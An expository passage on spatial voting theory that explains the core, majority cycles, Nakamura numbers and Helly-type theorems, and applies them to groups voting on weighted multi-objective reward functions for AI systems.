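# Nakamura numbers and empty cores when groups vote on AI objectives with many dimensions

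## Voting on an objective that has several dimensions

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. One branch of it, the spatial model of voting, treats options as points on a line if they differ in one respect, on a plane if they differ in two, and so on. The economist Duncan Black began this branch in the 1940s with a theory of committees, and political scientists have since applied it to legislatures and elections. Its central concept is the core, the set of options that no group of voters with enough votes to change the outcome would agree to replace. When the options lie on a line, the core of majority rule always contains at least one option under mild assumptions about preferences, but on a plane it is usually empty. The number of dimensions a voting rule can handle before its core may be empty depends on the rule's Nakamura number, which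 is determined by which groups of voters can win.

The spatial model is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers have begun to ask groups of people what AI systems should aim at. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) describes a shift from learning what one teacher wants to aligning a system with whole societies, and gives as examples OpenAI's "democratic inputs to AI" programme and Meta's citizens' assembly on AI governance. If such a group votes on an objective that is a list of numbers, the spatial model describes its situation. No published paper seems to have applied the core of majority rule to AI objectives, so this application is an inference from theorems about committees, and its validity depends on how closely votes on AI objectives resemble committee votes.

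### An objective as a point in a space

Developers often build an AI's objective from several reward functions, each of which scores the system's answer to a request on one quality, such as helpfulness. They then train the system to maximize a weighted sum of the scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, name helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as qualities that trade off against one another, and write the trade-off as a list of non-negative weights that sum to one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses the same weighted sum for any number of reward functions and subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model.

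Such a list is an objective vector, a point in a space whose dimension is the number of quantities that can vary independently. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.2 for humour. Because the weights sum to one, the first two determine the third. Three weights therefore have two dimensions, and all the possible lists fill a flat triangle whose corners are the objectives that put all the weight on one quality. In general, k weights that sum to one have k − 1 dimensions, so two weights have only one. The model that Lee and colleagues train takes its weights from the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and every such instruction is a position on a line from wholly harmless to wholly helpful.

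In effect, people have already voted on points of this sort. In the Moral Machine, an online survey, millions of participants judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. Noothigattu and colleagues later proposed using each participant's answers to infer a list of numbers, one for each attribute of the people at risk, and averaging the lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, point out that participants are then voting on the parameters of a ranking algorithm, not on the outcomes themselves. Doubling every number in the averaged list changes no ranking, so only the list's direction matters, and d numbers again leave d − 1 dimensions. Real objectives may have many more dimensions than these examples suggest.

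No vote is needed if all users can choose their own weights, which the method of Lee and colleagues is meant to allow by serving every trade-off with one model. A group has to decide together only on what applies to everybody, such as a default setting or the treatment of requests that endanger other people. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), participants in a public vote marked their support for written objectives for a language model, and the researchers ratified those with more than 75% overall support and more than 66% on a further measure, "bridging" support. In the simulation of *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023), the users of an AI system voted on how it should combine its objectives. High approval for one objective doesn't show whether another would have beaten it in a direct contest, and the core depends on such contests.

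### Voters, coalitions and the core

The model has n voters, each with an ideal point, which is the objective that voter likes best. Voters and objectives therefore lie in the same space, as they do in some alignment research. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), each voter ranks answers by a linear reward function, and the voting rule must produce another linear reward function.

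The simplest assumption about the rest of a voter's preferences is that they are Euclidean, meaning that the voter prefers whichever of two points is nearer to the ideal point. On a plane, the points a voter prefers to some point x then fill a disc centred on the ideal point, with x on its rim. A weaker assumption is that preferences are convex, meaning that the set of points a voter prefers to x contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members. This allows the set to be an ellipse, for example, so a voter can care more about one dimension than another. The Euclidean assumption is a real simplification for weights on reward functions, because voters presumably care about how the system behaves, and a shift of 0.1 in a weight may change its behaviour a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another.

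A voting rule determines which groups of voters, called winning coalitions, can replace one point by another. Under a q-rule, any q of the n voters form a winning coalition. The number q must be more than half of n, since otherwise two separate coalitions could both win. Majority rule among three voters is the q-rule with q = 2, and unanimity is the q-rule with q = n. A point y beats a point x if every member of some winning coalition prefers y to x. The core is the set of points that no other point beats.

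*The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari, 1997) uses papal elections to show why the size of the required majority matters. When a simple majority of the cardinals could choose a pope, the church several times had a pope and an antipope competing for power. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council raised the requirement to two thirds. A rival then had to persuade at least half of the pope's original supporters to switch sides in order to replace him.

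### One dimension: the median voter

Black proved in 1948 that majority rule has a core if the options lie on a line, the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter prefers the nearer of two points on the same side of their ideal point. The core is then the ideal point of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Euclidean preferences are always single-peaked on a line.

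To prove this, let m be the median ideal point and z any point to its left. Every voter whose ideal point is at m or to its right prefers m to z, because m is either that voter's ideal point or lies between it and z. These voters are a majority, so m beats z. If z is to the right of m, the same argument works with the voters at m or to its left, so m beats every other point. Saari stresses that this result is robust, because even if all the voters change their minds, there is still a median voter and the same argument applies.

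Five voters with ideal points at −8, −3, 1, 5 and 12 will settle on 1 under majority rule. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) describes the core on a line under stricter rules. If four of the five must agree to a change, the core is the interval from −3 to 5, because fewer than four ideal points lie on either side of any point in it. If all five must agree, the core runs from −8 to 12. With an even number of voters, the core under majority rule is the interval between the two middle ideal points.

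So a committee that sets only the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness has a stable answer, because the members' ideal shares lie on a line from 0% to 100% and the middle one beats the rest. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's conclusion does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. An example with three voters is enough to show why.

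### Two dimensions: a committee of three

Three people, A, B and C, must choose two settings of an AI system by majority vote, so any two of them can decide the outcome. One setting is how cautious the system is with risky requests, and the other is how readily it gives political opinions. Both scales run from −15 to 15, and higher numbers mean more caution or more readiness. A's ideal point is (0,0). B agrees with A about politics but wants more caution, so B's ideal point is (4,0). C agrees with A about caution but wants the system to give political opinions more readily, so C's ideal point is (0,4). All three have Euclidean preferences.

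A and B cannot agree to replace a point x that lies on the straight segment between their ideal points. The distances from x to the two ideal points add up to 4, the length of the segment. A point nearer to both would have distances that add up to less than 4, which is impossible because a straight line is the shortest path between two points.

If x lies off the segment between A and B, both voters will vote for another point over x. Let y be the point of the segment nearest to x. At y, the angle between the directions towards x and A is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a short step from y towards A would come closer to x. In the triangle with corners x, y and A, the side from x to A is opposite this angle and is therefore the longest, so y is nearer to A than x is. (If y is A, this is obvious.) The same holds for B, so both vote for y.

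The argument works for any pair of voters. No pair can both prefer another setting to a point in the core, so such a point would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle. The sides AB and AC meet only at A, and BC does not pass through A, so the core is empty and every possible setting loses to some other setting.

For example, a majority can defeat (0,0), even though two of the three members want 0 on each scale. B and C both prefer (2,2), which is about 2.83 away from each of them, while (0,0) is 4 away. A and B then prefer (2,0) to (2,2), and A and C prefer (0,0) to (2,0).

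| Setting in force (caution, political opinions) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Setting that beats it | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | (2,2) | B and C |
| (2,2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | (2,0) | A and B |
| (2,0) | 2 | 2 | 4.47 | (0,0) | A and C |

This is a majority cycle, a sequence of points in which each loses to the next and the last loses to the first. Each member's preferences are consistent and stay fixed, but the pair that makes up the majority changes from one vote to the next. The lecture slides *Spatial Voting (Multiple Dimensions)* trace this step by step for a longer cycle among three voters. When there is a cycle, no ranking of the options can agree with the majority on every pair. This limits conditions like pairwise majority consistency, which *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* defines for rules that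 turn many voters' comparisons into one reward function. That condition constrains a rule only when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

Averaging the three ideal points gives about (1.33, 1.33), which also loses, because A and B both prefer (1.33, 0). Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, show geometrically why central points fare no better. Each voter prefers the points inside a disc centered on their ideal point, with the current point on its edge. Where two voters' discs overlap, they form a petal of points that both would vote for. A point inside the triangle has three petals around it, one for each pair of voters. If the point is on a side, the petal for the two voters at the ends of that side disappears, and if it is at a corner, only one petal remains. At least one petal is always left, so some pair always prefers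 another point.

The core is empty for any three ideal points that do not lie on one line, because they form a triangle, and the sides of a triangle have no point in common. If C's ideal point were (8,0), all three would lie on a line, B would be the median voter, and B's ideal point would be the core. The same holds when people vote on the weights of reward functions, as long as they have Euclidean preferences over those weights. Three people who vote on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness have a core, but if they add humour to the mixture, the core is empty unless their three ideal mixtures lie on a line.

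### What an empty core means

When the core is empty, whatever setting is in force, two members prefer a different one and have the votes to adopt it. How often they would do so depends partly on how hard the setting is to change. A developer who has to train a separate model for every list of weights has a reason to keep the current setting even when the committee prefers another. That reason is much weaker with a model like that of Lee and colleagues, where changing the objective only takes a new line in the prompt.

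The committee could get a core by adopting a stricter rule. Under unanimity, the core is the whole triangle with corners A, B and C, because any move from a point inside it takes the system further from at least one member's ideal point. Miller notes that a large core leaves the outcome unchanged even when preferences shift, which can end in gridlock. If the system starts at B's ideal point, B alone can keep it there. A small core would be better than an empty core or a large one. How strict a rule must be to guarantee a core depends on the number of dimensions.

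A group can still reach a decision when the core is empty. Grofman and Feld compare the usual committee procedure to the children's game King of the Hill. Each new option is voted on against the current winner, and an option that has lost cannot return, so the group has a decision after a fixed number of rounds. That decision may depend on the agenda, the order in which proposals come to the vote. If the committee of three starts with (0,0) and then considers (2,2) and (2,0), it ends at (2,0). If it starts with (2,2) and then considers (2,0) and (0,0), it ends at (0,0). A chair who knows the members' preferences can make any of these three settings win by bringing it to the vote last.

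Actual committees may behave better than this suggests. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) reports a series of laboratory experiments in which members had relatively fixed preferences, and compares the outcomes with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When a core existed, it predicted the outcome better than any rival concept, and even without one, outcomes varied less than some of the theory would imply. Results also differed considerably between high-stakes and low-stakes committees, which is a reason for caution in applying them to a vote on what an AI system should do.

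## The Nakamura number of a voting rule

The committee of three had an empty core because any two members could change the setting and nobody belonged to all three pairs. If one member had belonged to every winning pair, no pair would have replaced that member's ideal point. The Nakamura number measures how close a voting rule comes to having such a member. It is the smallest number of winning coalitions that share no member, and it is infinite if all winning coalitions share one. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a group voting on a finite list of options is sure to have a nonempty core exactly when the number of options is less than the Nakamura number.

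The Nakamura number depends only on which coalitions can win, so one can compute it without knowing the voters' preferences. The calculations below assume that a winning coalition still wins if more voters join it.

### Five voters under majority rule

In a group of five voters where any three or more form a winning coalition, any two winning coalitions share a member, because their sizes add up to at least six. The Nakamura number is therefore more than 2. With the voters numbered 1 to 5, *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) lists three winning coalitions with no common member: {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Only voter 3 belongs to both of the first two, and voter 3 is not in the third, so the Nakamura number is 3.

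The Nakamura number is also the smallest number of groups into which the voters can be divided so that no group can block a change. This gives a quicker way to find it, which also works for more complicated rules. A group can block a change if the remaining voters are not a winning coalition. Under majority rule, three of five voters can block and two cannot. To see why the two numbers are equal, take some winning coalitions that have no common member. Every voter is absent from at least one of them, so we can assign each voter to a coalition that doesn't include them. This divides the voters into groups, one for each coalition, and no group can block because its coalition wins without it. Conversely, if the voters divide into groups that cannot block, the coalitions formed by everybody outside each group all win and have no common member.

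The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of groups the voters can be divided into so that no group can block a decision on its own. With five voters under majority rule, any three can block, so each group can have at most two members. The Nakamura number is therefore three, with two groups of two and one group of one.

### The formula for q-rules

Under a q-rule, a group with at most n − q members cannot block. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of such groups needed to include all n voters, which is n/(n − q), rounded up.

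| Votes required | Largest group that cannot block | n/(n − q) | Nakamura number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 67 of 100 | 33 | 3.03 | 4 |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 91 of 100 | 9 | 11.11 | 12 |

Because of the rounding, raising the requirement by one vote sometimes changes the Nakamura number and sometimes doesn't. If 66 of 100 votes are enough, three groups of at most 34 can include everyone, and the number is 3. At 67, three groups of 33 include only 99 people, so a fourth is needed. The number stays at 4 until the requirement passes 75 votes. Close to unanimity it rises faster, from 10 at 90 votes to 12 at 91, so no requirement gives 11. The two-thirds rule for papal elections gives 3 if the number of cardinals is divisible by three and, in any college of six or more, 4 if it is not.

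Majority rule has a Nakamura number of 3 for almost any number of voters, whether a committee of three or an electorate of a million. With an odd number of voters, 2m + 1, a group of up to m cannot block. Two such groups leave out at least one voter, so it takes three to include everyone. With an even number, 2m, a majority takes m + 1 votes, so a group that cannot block has at most m − 1 members, and two such groups leave out at least two voters. A third group can include the remaining two if there are at least six voters. With four voters, a group that cannot block has only one member, so the Nakamura number is 4. With two voters, majority rule is unanimity.

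A vetoer makes the number infinite, because a vetoer can block alone and so cannot belong to any non-blocking group. Without a vetoer, each voter alone is a non-blocking group, so the number is at most n. Freixas and Kurz prove that the only rule that reaches n is the one under which any n − 1 voters win. For a committee of three, that rule is majority rule, so no other rule gives a finite number above 3.

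The size of the smallest winning coalition also limits the Nakamura number. *Computability of simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2007) restates Nakamura's result that, if nobody has a veto, the number is at most one more than the size of this coalition. Everybody outside the coalition can form one group, since the coalition wins without them, and each member can form a group alone, since no member has a veto. If any three people in a large organisation can change an AI system's objective by themselves, the number is at most 4, however many others have a vote.

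### Nakamura's theorem for a finite list

The theorem assumes that each voter's preferences are acyclic, meaning that no chain of preferences leads back to its starting point. A voter cannot, for example, prefer y to x, z to y and x to z. Given a finite list of options, the core is non-empty for every combination of acyclic preferences if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

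To prove that the core is nonempty when a finite list has fewer options than the Nakamura number, suppose that the core is empty. Every option then loses to another option on the list. Because the list is finite, moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier option, which gives a cycle. At each step of the cycle, a winning coalition unanimously prefers the next option. The cycle has at most as many steps as there are options, which is fewer than the Nakamura number, so these coalitions have a common member. That voter prefers each option in the cycle to the one before it, which contradicts the assumption of acyclic preferences.

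To prove the other direction, let k be the Nakamura number and suppose there are at least k options. Take k winning coalitions S₁, ..., Sₖ with no common member, and k options x₁, ..., xₖ. We want preferences under which S₁ replaces x₁ with x₂, S₂ replaces x₂ with x₃, and so on, until Sₖ replaces xₖ with x₁.

Every voter is absent from at least one coalition. For each voter, we choose one such coalition, Sⱼ, and have the voter rank the options, from best to worst, as xⱼ, xⱼ₋₁, ..., x₁, xₖ, xₖ₋₁, ..., xⱼ₊₁. This voter supports every step of the cycle except the one from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁, and the coalition responsible for that step, Sⱼ, does not include the voter. The members of each coalition therefore all support its step, so each of the k options loses to the next one in the cycle. Everyone ranks any other options below these k, so those options lose to x₁ unanimously. The core is therefore empty.

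The rankings in this proof all list the options in the same cyclic order but start at different places. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979) use the same construction in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*. It gives every voter a complete ranking without ties, so the limit remains even if every voter prefers one option to the other in every pair.

Suppose that five people choose how an AI system should answer medical questions. It can refuse, answer in general terms or answer in full. The three coalitions from the calculation for five voters give these rankings:

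| Voters | Coalition from which they are absent | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4 and 5 | General, refuse, full |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Full, general, refuse |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | Refuse, full, general |

General answers beat refusal by three votes to two, full answers beat general ones by three to two, and refusal beats full answers by four to one. This cycle depends on voters 4 and 5 ranking the middle option last, perhaps because they think vague medical advice is worst. If all the voters had single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite would be in the core. Nakamura's theorem covers the worst case, so with too many options the rule no longer guarantees a core, though one may still exist.

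Majority rule with five voters guarantees a nonempty core only when there are at most two options. With 100 voters, requiring 67 votes guarantees one for up to three options, requiring 90 votes for up to nine, and requiring 91 votes for up to eleven.

A group that votes on weights for three reward functions usually has many more options than that. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and sum to one, there are 66 possible lists. With 100 voters and no vetoer, only a 99-vote requirement gives a Nakamura number above 66. The theorem is this strict because it covers every possible ranking of the 66 lists, including many that a voter with Euclidean preferences could not hold. When preferences are convex, the Nakamura number limits the number of dimensions instead of the number of options.

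### Weaker assumptions and unequal thresholds

People who compare objectives with several dimensions may have cyclic preferences. Kumabe and Mihara (2010), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, assume only that each voter has at least one option on the list to which they prefer no other. They prove that the limit on the number of options stays the same.

Their result has a short proof. A voter is dissatisfied with an option if the voter prefers another option on the list. Suppose that every option has a winning coalition of voters who are dissatisfied with it. If there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, these coalitions have a common member. This voter is dissatisfied with every option, which contradicts the assumption that everybody has a favourite. At least one option therefore has no winning coalition of dissatisfied voters. No other option can beat it, because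 everybody who votes to replace it is dissatisfied with it. With a vetoer the Nakamura number is infinite, so the same argument shows that the core is non-empty even when there are infinitely many options, provided that everybody has a favourite.

The same limit applies to another idea of a stable outcome, the stable set. No option in a stable set beats another, and every option outside the set loses to one inside it. Muto (1984), in *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences*, proves for finite lists that the condition that guarantees a core is also necessary and sufficient for a unique stable set. The medical questions example has no stable set, because in any two of the three options one beats the other, and any single option loses to one of the remaining two.

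Some groups may want to require more votes for some options than for others. Ishikawa and Nakamura extend the theorem to such rules and use the extension to derive a condition that they credit to Polishchuk. If there are n voters and option x needs h(x) votes, a core exists for all acyclic preferences exactly when the sum of n − h(x) over all options is less than n. Suppose that 100 people choose among three objectives and each objective needs 60 votes. The sum is 40 + 40 + 40 = 120, so the core may be empty. If the riskiest objective needs 81 votes and the other two still need 60, the sum is 40 + 40 + 19 = 99, and there is always a core. This is because a winning coalition for objective x leaves out at most n − h(x) voters, so three winning coalitions, one for each objective, leave out at most 99 people in total, and at least one voter belongs to all three. Requiring 67 votes for every objective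 would give the same guarantee, but it would make the two less risky objectives harder to adopt.

### Weighted votes

Organisations that set an objective jointly may give some members more votes than others, for instance according to how much each member pays. Let W be the total number of votes and q the number required. A group with at most W − q votes cannot block a decision. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of such groups into which all the voters can be divided. Freixas and Kurz relate this to the cutting stock problem, in which a workshop has to cut ordered lengths from as few rods as possible.

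The boxes must have room for all the votes, so the number is at least W/(W − q), rounded up. Freixas and Kurz also prove an upper bound for rules without a vetoer. If the weights and the requirement are whole numbers and w is the largest weight, the number is at most W/(W − q − w + 1), rounded up. This is because a box filled until the next voter does not fit contains at least W − q − w + 1 votes. If everybody has one vote, the two bounds are equal and give the formula for q-rules.

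With unequal weights the bounds can be far apart. In one example in Freixas and Kurz, ten voters have 9 votes each, four have 2 and two have 1, and a proposal needs 90 of the 100 votes to pass. The lower bound is 10, which is the exact Nakamura number for 100 people with one vote each, and the upper bound is 50. A group that cannot block has at most 10 votes, so one that includes a 9-vote voter can add only a single 1-vote voter. Covering the ten 9-vote voters therefore takes ten groups, and the 2-vote voters need an eleventh, so the Nakamura number is 11.

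The same voting rule can also have different lower bounds, depending on the weights and quota used to describe it. Suppose that five members have 9 votes each and five have 7, and that a change requires 60 of the 80 votes. The lower bound is 80/20 = 4. But any eight members have at least 62 votes and no seven have more than 59, so the rule is equivalent to requiring eight of the ten members to agree, and its Nakamura number is 10/2 = 5.

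These gaps are mainly a problem for small bodies. Freixas and Kurz prove that the lower bound becomes exact if each voter is replaced by enough voters of the same weight and the required share of the votes stays the same. Calculating the number for an arbitrary weighted rule can still be difficult. Even deciding whether it is 2 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. When the rule requires exactly half the votes and there is no vetoer, this amounts to deciding whether the voters can be split into two camps of equal weight.

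### Two chambers, several conditions and vetoes

Suppose a change needs approval from two separate bodies, four of five developers and a majority of a citizens' panel of 99. The developers' rule has the number 5, and the citizens' rule has the number 3. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, prove that if two chambers have no members in common and neither has a vetoer, the number of the combined rule is the larger of the two, so here it is 5. This is the smallest number of groups into which everyone can be divided so that a change can still pass without any one group. Each developer must be in a separate group, and the citizens can be split equally among three of those groups. Two chambers of five that both use majority rule have the number 3, the same as one chamber. Adding the second chamber makes change harder but doesn't increase the number of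 options for which a core is guaranteed.

Freixas and Kurz point out that if the same voters have to meet several conditions at once, the Nakamura number is at least as large as under any one of them. If 100 voters had to meet both thresholds from *Chain of Alignment* to replace one objective with another, requiring more than 75% overall support would already make the number 5, and the condition on bridging support could raise it but not lower it.

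Offering several ways to win has the opposite effect. The Nakamura number is then at most the smallest number that any of those ways would have on its own. Suppose any four of five committee members can change an objective, but members 1, 2 and 3 together can also do so in an emergency. Members 4 and 5 can then no longer block a change together, so they fit into one group. The other three still need a group each, so the number falls from 5 to 4.

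If every change needs the developer's consent, the developer is a vetoer and the Nakamura number is infinite. The developer's favourite objective is then in the core, whatever the others want. If the others can override the veto, the number may be no larger than under majority rule. Suppose a change needs either the developer and five members of a nine-member panel, or eight members of the panel without the developer. The Nakamura number is then 3, because the ten voters can be divided into three groups that each cannot block a change. The first group is the developer and one panel member, whom the other eight can override. Those eight form two groups of four, and neither can block because the developer and the remaining five panel members can still make a change. If overriding the veto took all nine panel members, the Nakamura number would be 4.

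### Deadlock

Kumabe and Mihara found that a rule without a vetoer can have a Nakamura number above 3 only if some coalition and its complement, meaning everyone else, both lose. This holds for every rule with finitely many voters, and for rules with infinitely many voters if an algorithm can determine which coalitions win.

Suppose that no voter has a veto and that for every coalition, either it or its complement wins. Then there are at least two different winning coalitions that would each lose if any member left. The voters who belong to both form a losing coalition, because they are only part of a coalition that needs all its members, so their complement wins. No voter belongs to this complement and both original coalitions, so the Nakamura number is at most 3.

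A higher number therefore means that some votes end in deadlock. If a change requires 67 votes out of 100, neither of two options can replace the other when the larger side has 66 votes or fewer. If it requires 91 votes, ten people can cause a deadlock by disagreeing with the other 90. In these cases the core exists partly because the rule does not rank the two options, so the option already in force stays in force. A veto does not prevent deadlock either, since neither the developer nor the panel in the earlier example can win without the other. Only a dictatorship has a number above 3 and no deadlocks.

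A rule that can end in deadlock may still have a low Nakamura number. Six voters under majority rule can split three against three, but the number is only 3. Two rules with the same number can also differ greatly in how often they end in deadlock. Kumabe and Mihara construct rules with any number k from 3 upwards by dividing the voters into k blocs and requiring at least k − 1 complete blocs to agree. With four blocs of 25 people, the number is 4, the same as for a rule that requires 67 of 100 votes. But two people from different blocs can stop any change under the bloc rule, while it takes 34 people under the 67-vote rule.

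## How many dimensions a voting rule can handle

If the weights can take any value and the members have convex preferences, the group doesn't need the near-unanimity that Nakamura's theorem requires for 66 lists of weights. The requirement then depends on the number of dimensions, which is only two for three reward functions.

The theorem applies when the possible objectives form a compact convex space. A space is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. Each voter's preferences must be convex and continuous, meaning that a voter who prefers y to x still does after a small enough change in either point. Under these conditions, the core is nonempty for every combination of preferences if and only if the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. Majority rule almost always has a Nakamura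 number of 3, so it guarantees a core only in one dimension. Requiring 67 of 100 votes raises the number to 4, which guarantees a core in up to two dimensions. If a voter has a veto, the number is infinite and the rule guarantees a core in any number of dimensions.

Several people proved this in stages. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved both directions for q-rules. Schofield (1984), in *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets*, showed that a core exists within the limit under any rule without a vetoer. Strnad (1985), in *The structure of continuous-valued neutral monotonic social functions*, proved both directions for general rules. Le Breton (1989), in *A note on balancedness and nonemptiness of the core in voting games*, credits the general result to Schofield, Strnad and a 1987 paper of his own. He also shows that the general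 result needed a new proof because Greenberg and Weber had strengthened the q-rule result by showing that q-rules produce what game theorists call balanced games, and other voting rules do not always do so.

### The core as an overlap of hulls

The proof is short if preferences are Euclidean. It uses the convex hull of a coalition's ideal points, which is the smallest convex set containing them. On a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, so the hull of three points is usually a triangle. The members of a coalition can agree to replace a point x exactly when x lies outside their hull.

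To see this, suppose first that x is in the hull and that every member prefers the same point y to x. Each member's ideal point is then nearer to y than to x, so it lies on y's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment from x to y (a plane in three dimensions). The hull of the ideal points therefore lies on that side too. But x is on the other side, which is a contradiction.

Suppose x is outside the hull, and let y be the point of the hull nearest to x. By the same argument as for the segments in the committee of three, every member is nearer to y than to x and so votes for y.

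The core is therefore the set of points that lie in the hulls of all winning coalitions at once. Saari uses this description for q-rules, and Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, prove it for any set of winning coalitions. (Their introduction puts the limit on dimensions at the Nakamura number itself, without subtracting 2. The committee of three, which has the number 3 and no core in two dimensions, is a counterexample.)

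Under a q-rule on a plane, a point x is in the core if no line through x has q or more ideal points strictly on one side. If 67 of 100 votes are required, every line through a core point has at most 66 ideal points strictly on either side. In one dimension with 51 votes required, a core point has at most 50 voters on either side, so it is a median.

### Why the hulls overlap

Eduard Helly proved in 1913 that if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point. *Voting in agreeable societies* (2008) applies the theorem to voters who each approve of a convex set of political platforms. In two dimensions, if every three voters approve of a platform in common, then some platform has everybody's approval. For the core, the sets are the convex hulls of the winning coalitions.

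On a plane, Helly's theorem has an elementary proof. Take four convex sets, any three of which share a point. Let p₁ be a point in sets 2, 3 and 4, let p₂ be a point in sets 1, 3 and 4, and choose p₃ and p₄ the same way. If the four points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross, number them so that one diagonal joins p₁ to p₃ and the other joins p₂ to p₄. Sets 2 and 4 both contain p₁ and p₃, so by convexity they contain the diagonal between them. Sets 1 and 3 contain the other diagonal for the same reason, so the crossing point belongs to all four sets.

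Otherwise, one of the points, say p₄, lies in the triangle formed by the other three. Set 4 contains the triangle's corners, so it also contains p₄, which already belongs to the other sets. If there are more than four sets, we can replace two of them by their overlap and repeat the argument until four are left. *Helly's Theorem and Its Relatives* illustrates the case of four sets with three overlapping shapes on a plane. Any convex set that meets each of the three pairwise overlaps must also meet the area common to all three.

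If the Nakamura number is at least d + 2, any d + 1 winning coalitions have a common member. That member's ideal point is in each coalition's hull, so any d + 1 hulls share a point. By Helly's theorem all the hulls share a point, and this point is in the core.

Suppose a fourth person, D, joins the committee of three from the first section, where A, B and C have the ideal points (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). A majority now takes three votes of four, which raises the Nakamura number from 3 to 4, so the committee must have a core on the plane. If D's ideal point is (4,4), the four ideal points form a square and the core is (2,2), where the diagonals cross. This is the only point that lies in all four triangles formed by the ideal points of the winning trios. A and B still prefer (2,0) to (2,2), but they now need a third vote, and neither C nor D will give it. If D's ideal point is instead (1,1),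 inside the triangle formed by the other three, then (1,1) is the core. Adding a fifth member would bring the Nakamura number back to 3, and a core on the plane would no longer be guaranteed.

Even when a core is known to exist, it can be hard to find. With 100 voters, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ coalitions of exactly 67, far too many to draw the hull of each. Martin and colleagues cite a proof that confirming a point is in the core is co-NP-complete even under majority rule with Euclidean preferences, so no known method is fast in all cases when there are many dimensions. Showing that a point is not in the core can be much easier, since one line or plane with too many voters on one side is enough.

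### Convex preferences that are not Euclidean

If preferences are convex but not Euclidean, the ideal points alone don't determine what a coalition can agree on. The general proof instead uses the set of all points that beat a given point x, and shows that x is never in the convex hull of that set.

The proof relies on Carathéodory's theorem, which says that every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. Suppose that x is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points that each beat it. If the Nakamura number is at least d + 2, the winning coalitions behind these points have a common member, who prefers each of the points to x. Because this voter's preferences are convex, the voter also prefers every weighted average of the points to x, including x itself. This is a contradiction, so x cannot lie in the convex hull of the points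 that beat it.

In the other half of the proof, we suppose that the core is empty, so every point loses to another one. By continuity, a point that beats x also beats everything close enough to x. Because the space is compact, we can choose finitely many points such that every point loses to at least one of them. For each x, take a weighted average of those points that beat x, with weights that change gradually as x moves. The space is convex, so this average lies in it, and sending x to the average is a continuous map from the space to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map sends at least one point to itself. That point is a weighted average of points that beat it, which is impossible.

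Freixas and Kurz say that when the Nakamura number is large, convex individual preferences guarantee convex social preferences. This holds in the weak sense of "convex" used in Schofield's *Existence of Equilibrium on a Manifold* (1984), where no point lies in the convex hull of the points preferred to it. The points that beat a given point may still form several separate regions.

### Voters at the corners of a simplex

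A simplex is the simplest solid in a given number of dimensions, such as a segment in one, a triangle in two or a tetrahedron in three. In d dimensions it has d + 1 corners. Suppose each corner is one voter's ideal point and any d of the d + 1 voters can decide. The Nakamura number is then d + 1, one less than the number needed to guarantee a nonempty core.

The hull of each winning coalition of d voters is the face opposite the corner of the voter it leaves out. Each point of the simplex is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that add up to one, and it lies on the face opposite a corner only if that corner has weight zero. A point on every face would have only zero weights, which cannot add up to one, so the faces have no common point and the core is empty. In two dimensions, this is the committee of three. In three dimensions, a group of four that needs three votes for a change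 may have no core, although it always has one on a plane.

The construction extends to any rule with a Nakamura number k of at most d + 1. Such a rule has k winning coalitions with no common member, so we can divide the voters into k groups, one outside each coalition, as in the previous section. We place each group at a different corner of a simplex with k corners. Each coalition leaves out the group at one corner, so its hull lies in the opposite face, and the k hulls again have no common point. The limit of k − 2 dimensions is therefore exact, even if all the voters have Euclidean preferences.

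Suppose that 100 people choose weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Of these, 34 want all the weight on helpfulness, 33 want it all on harmlessness and 33 want it all on humour. If 66 votes are enough, any two blocs can overrule the third. If the weights start out equal, the helpfulness and harmlessness blocs would drop humour and split its share between them. Any mixture can be defeated this way, because at least one quality must have some weight, and the other two blocs can vote to split that weight between their own qualities.

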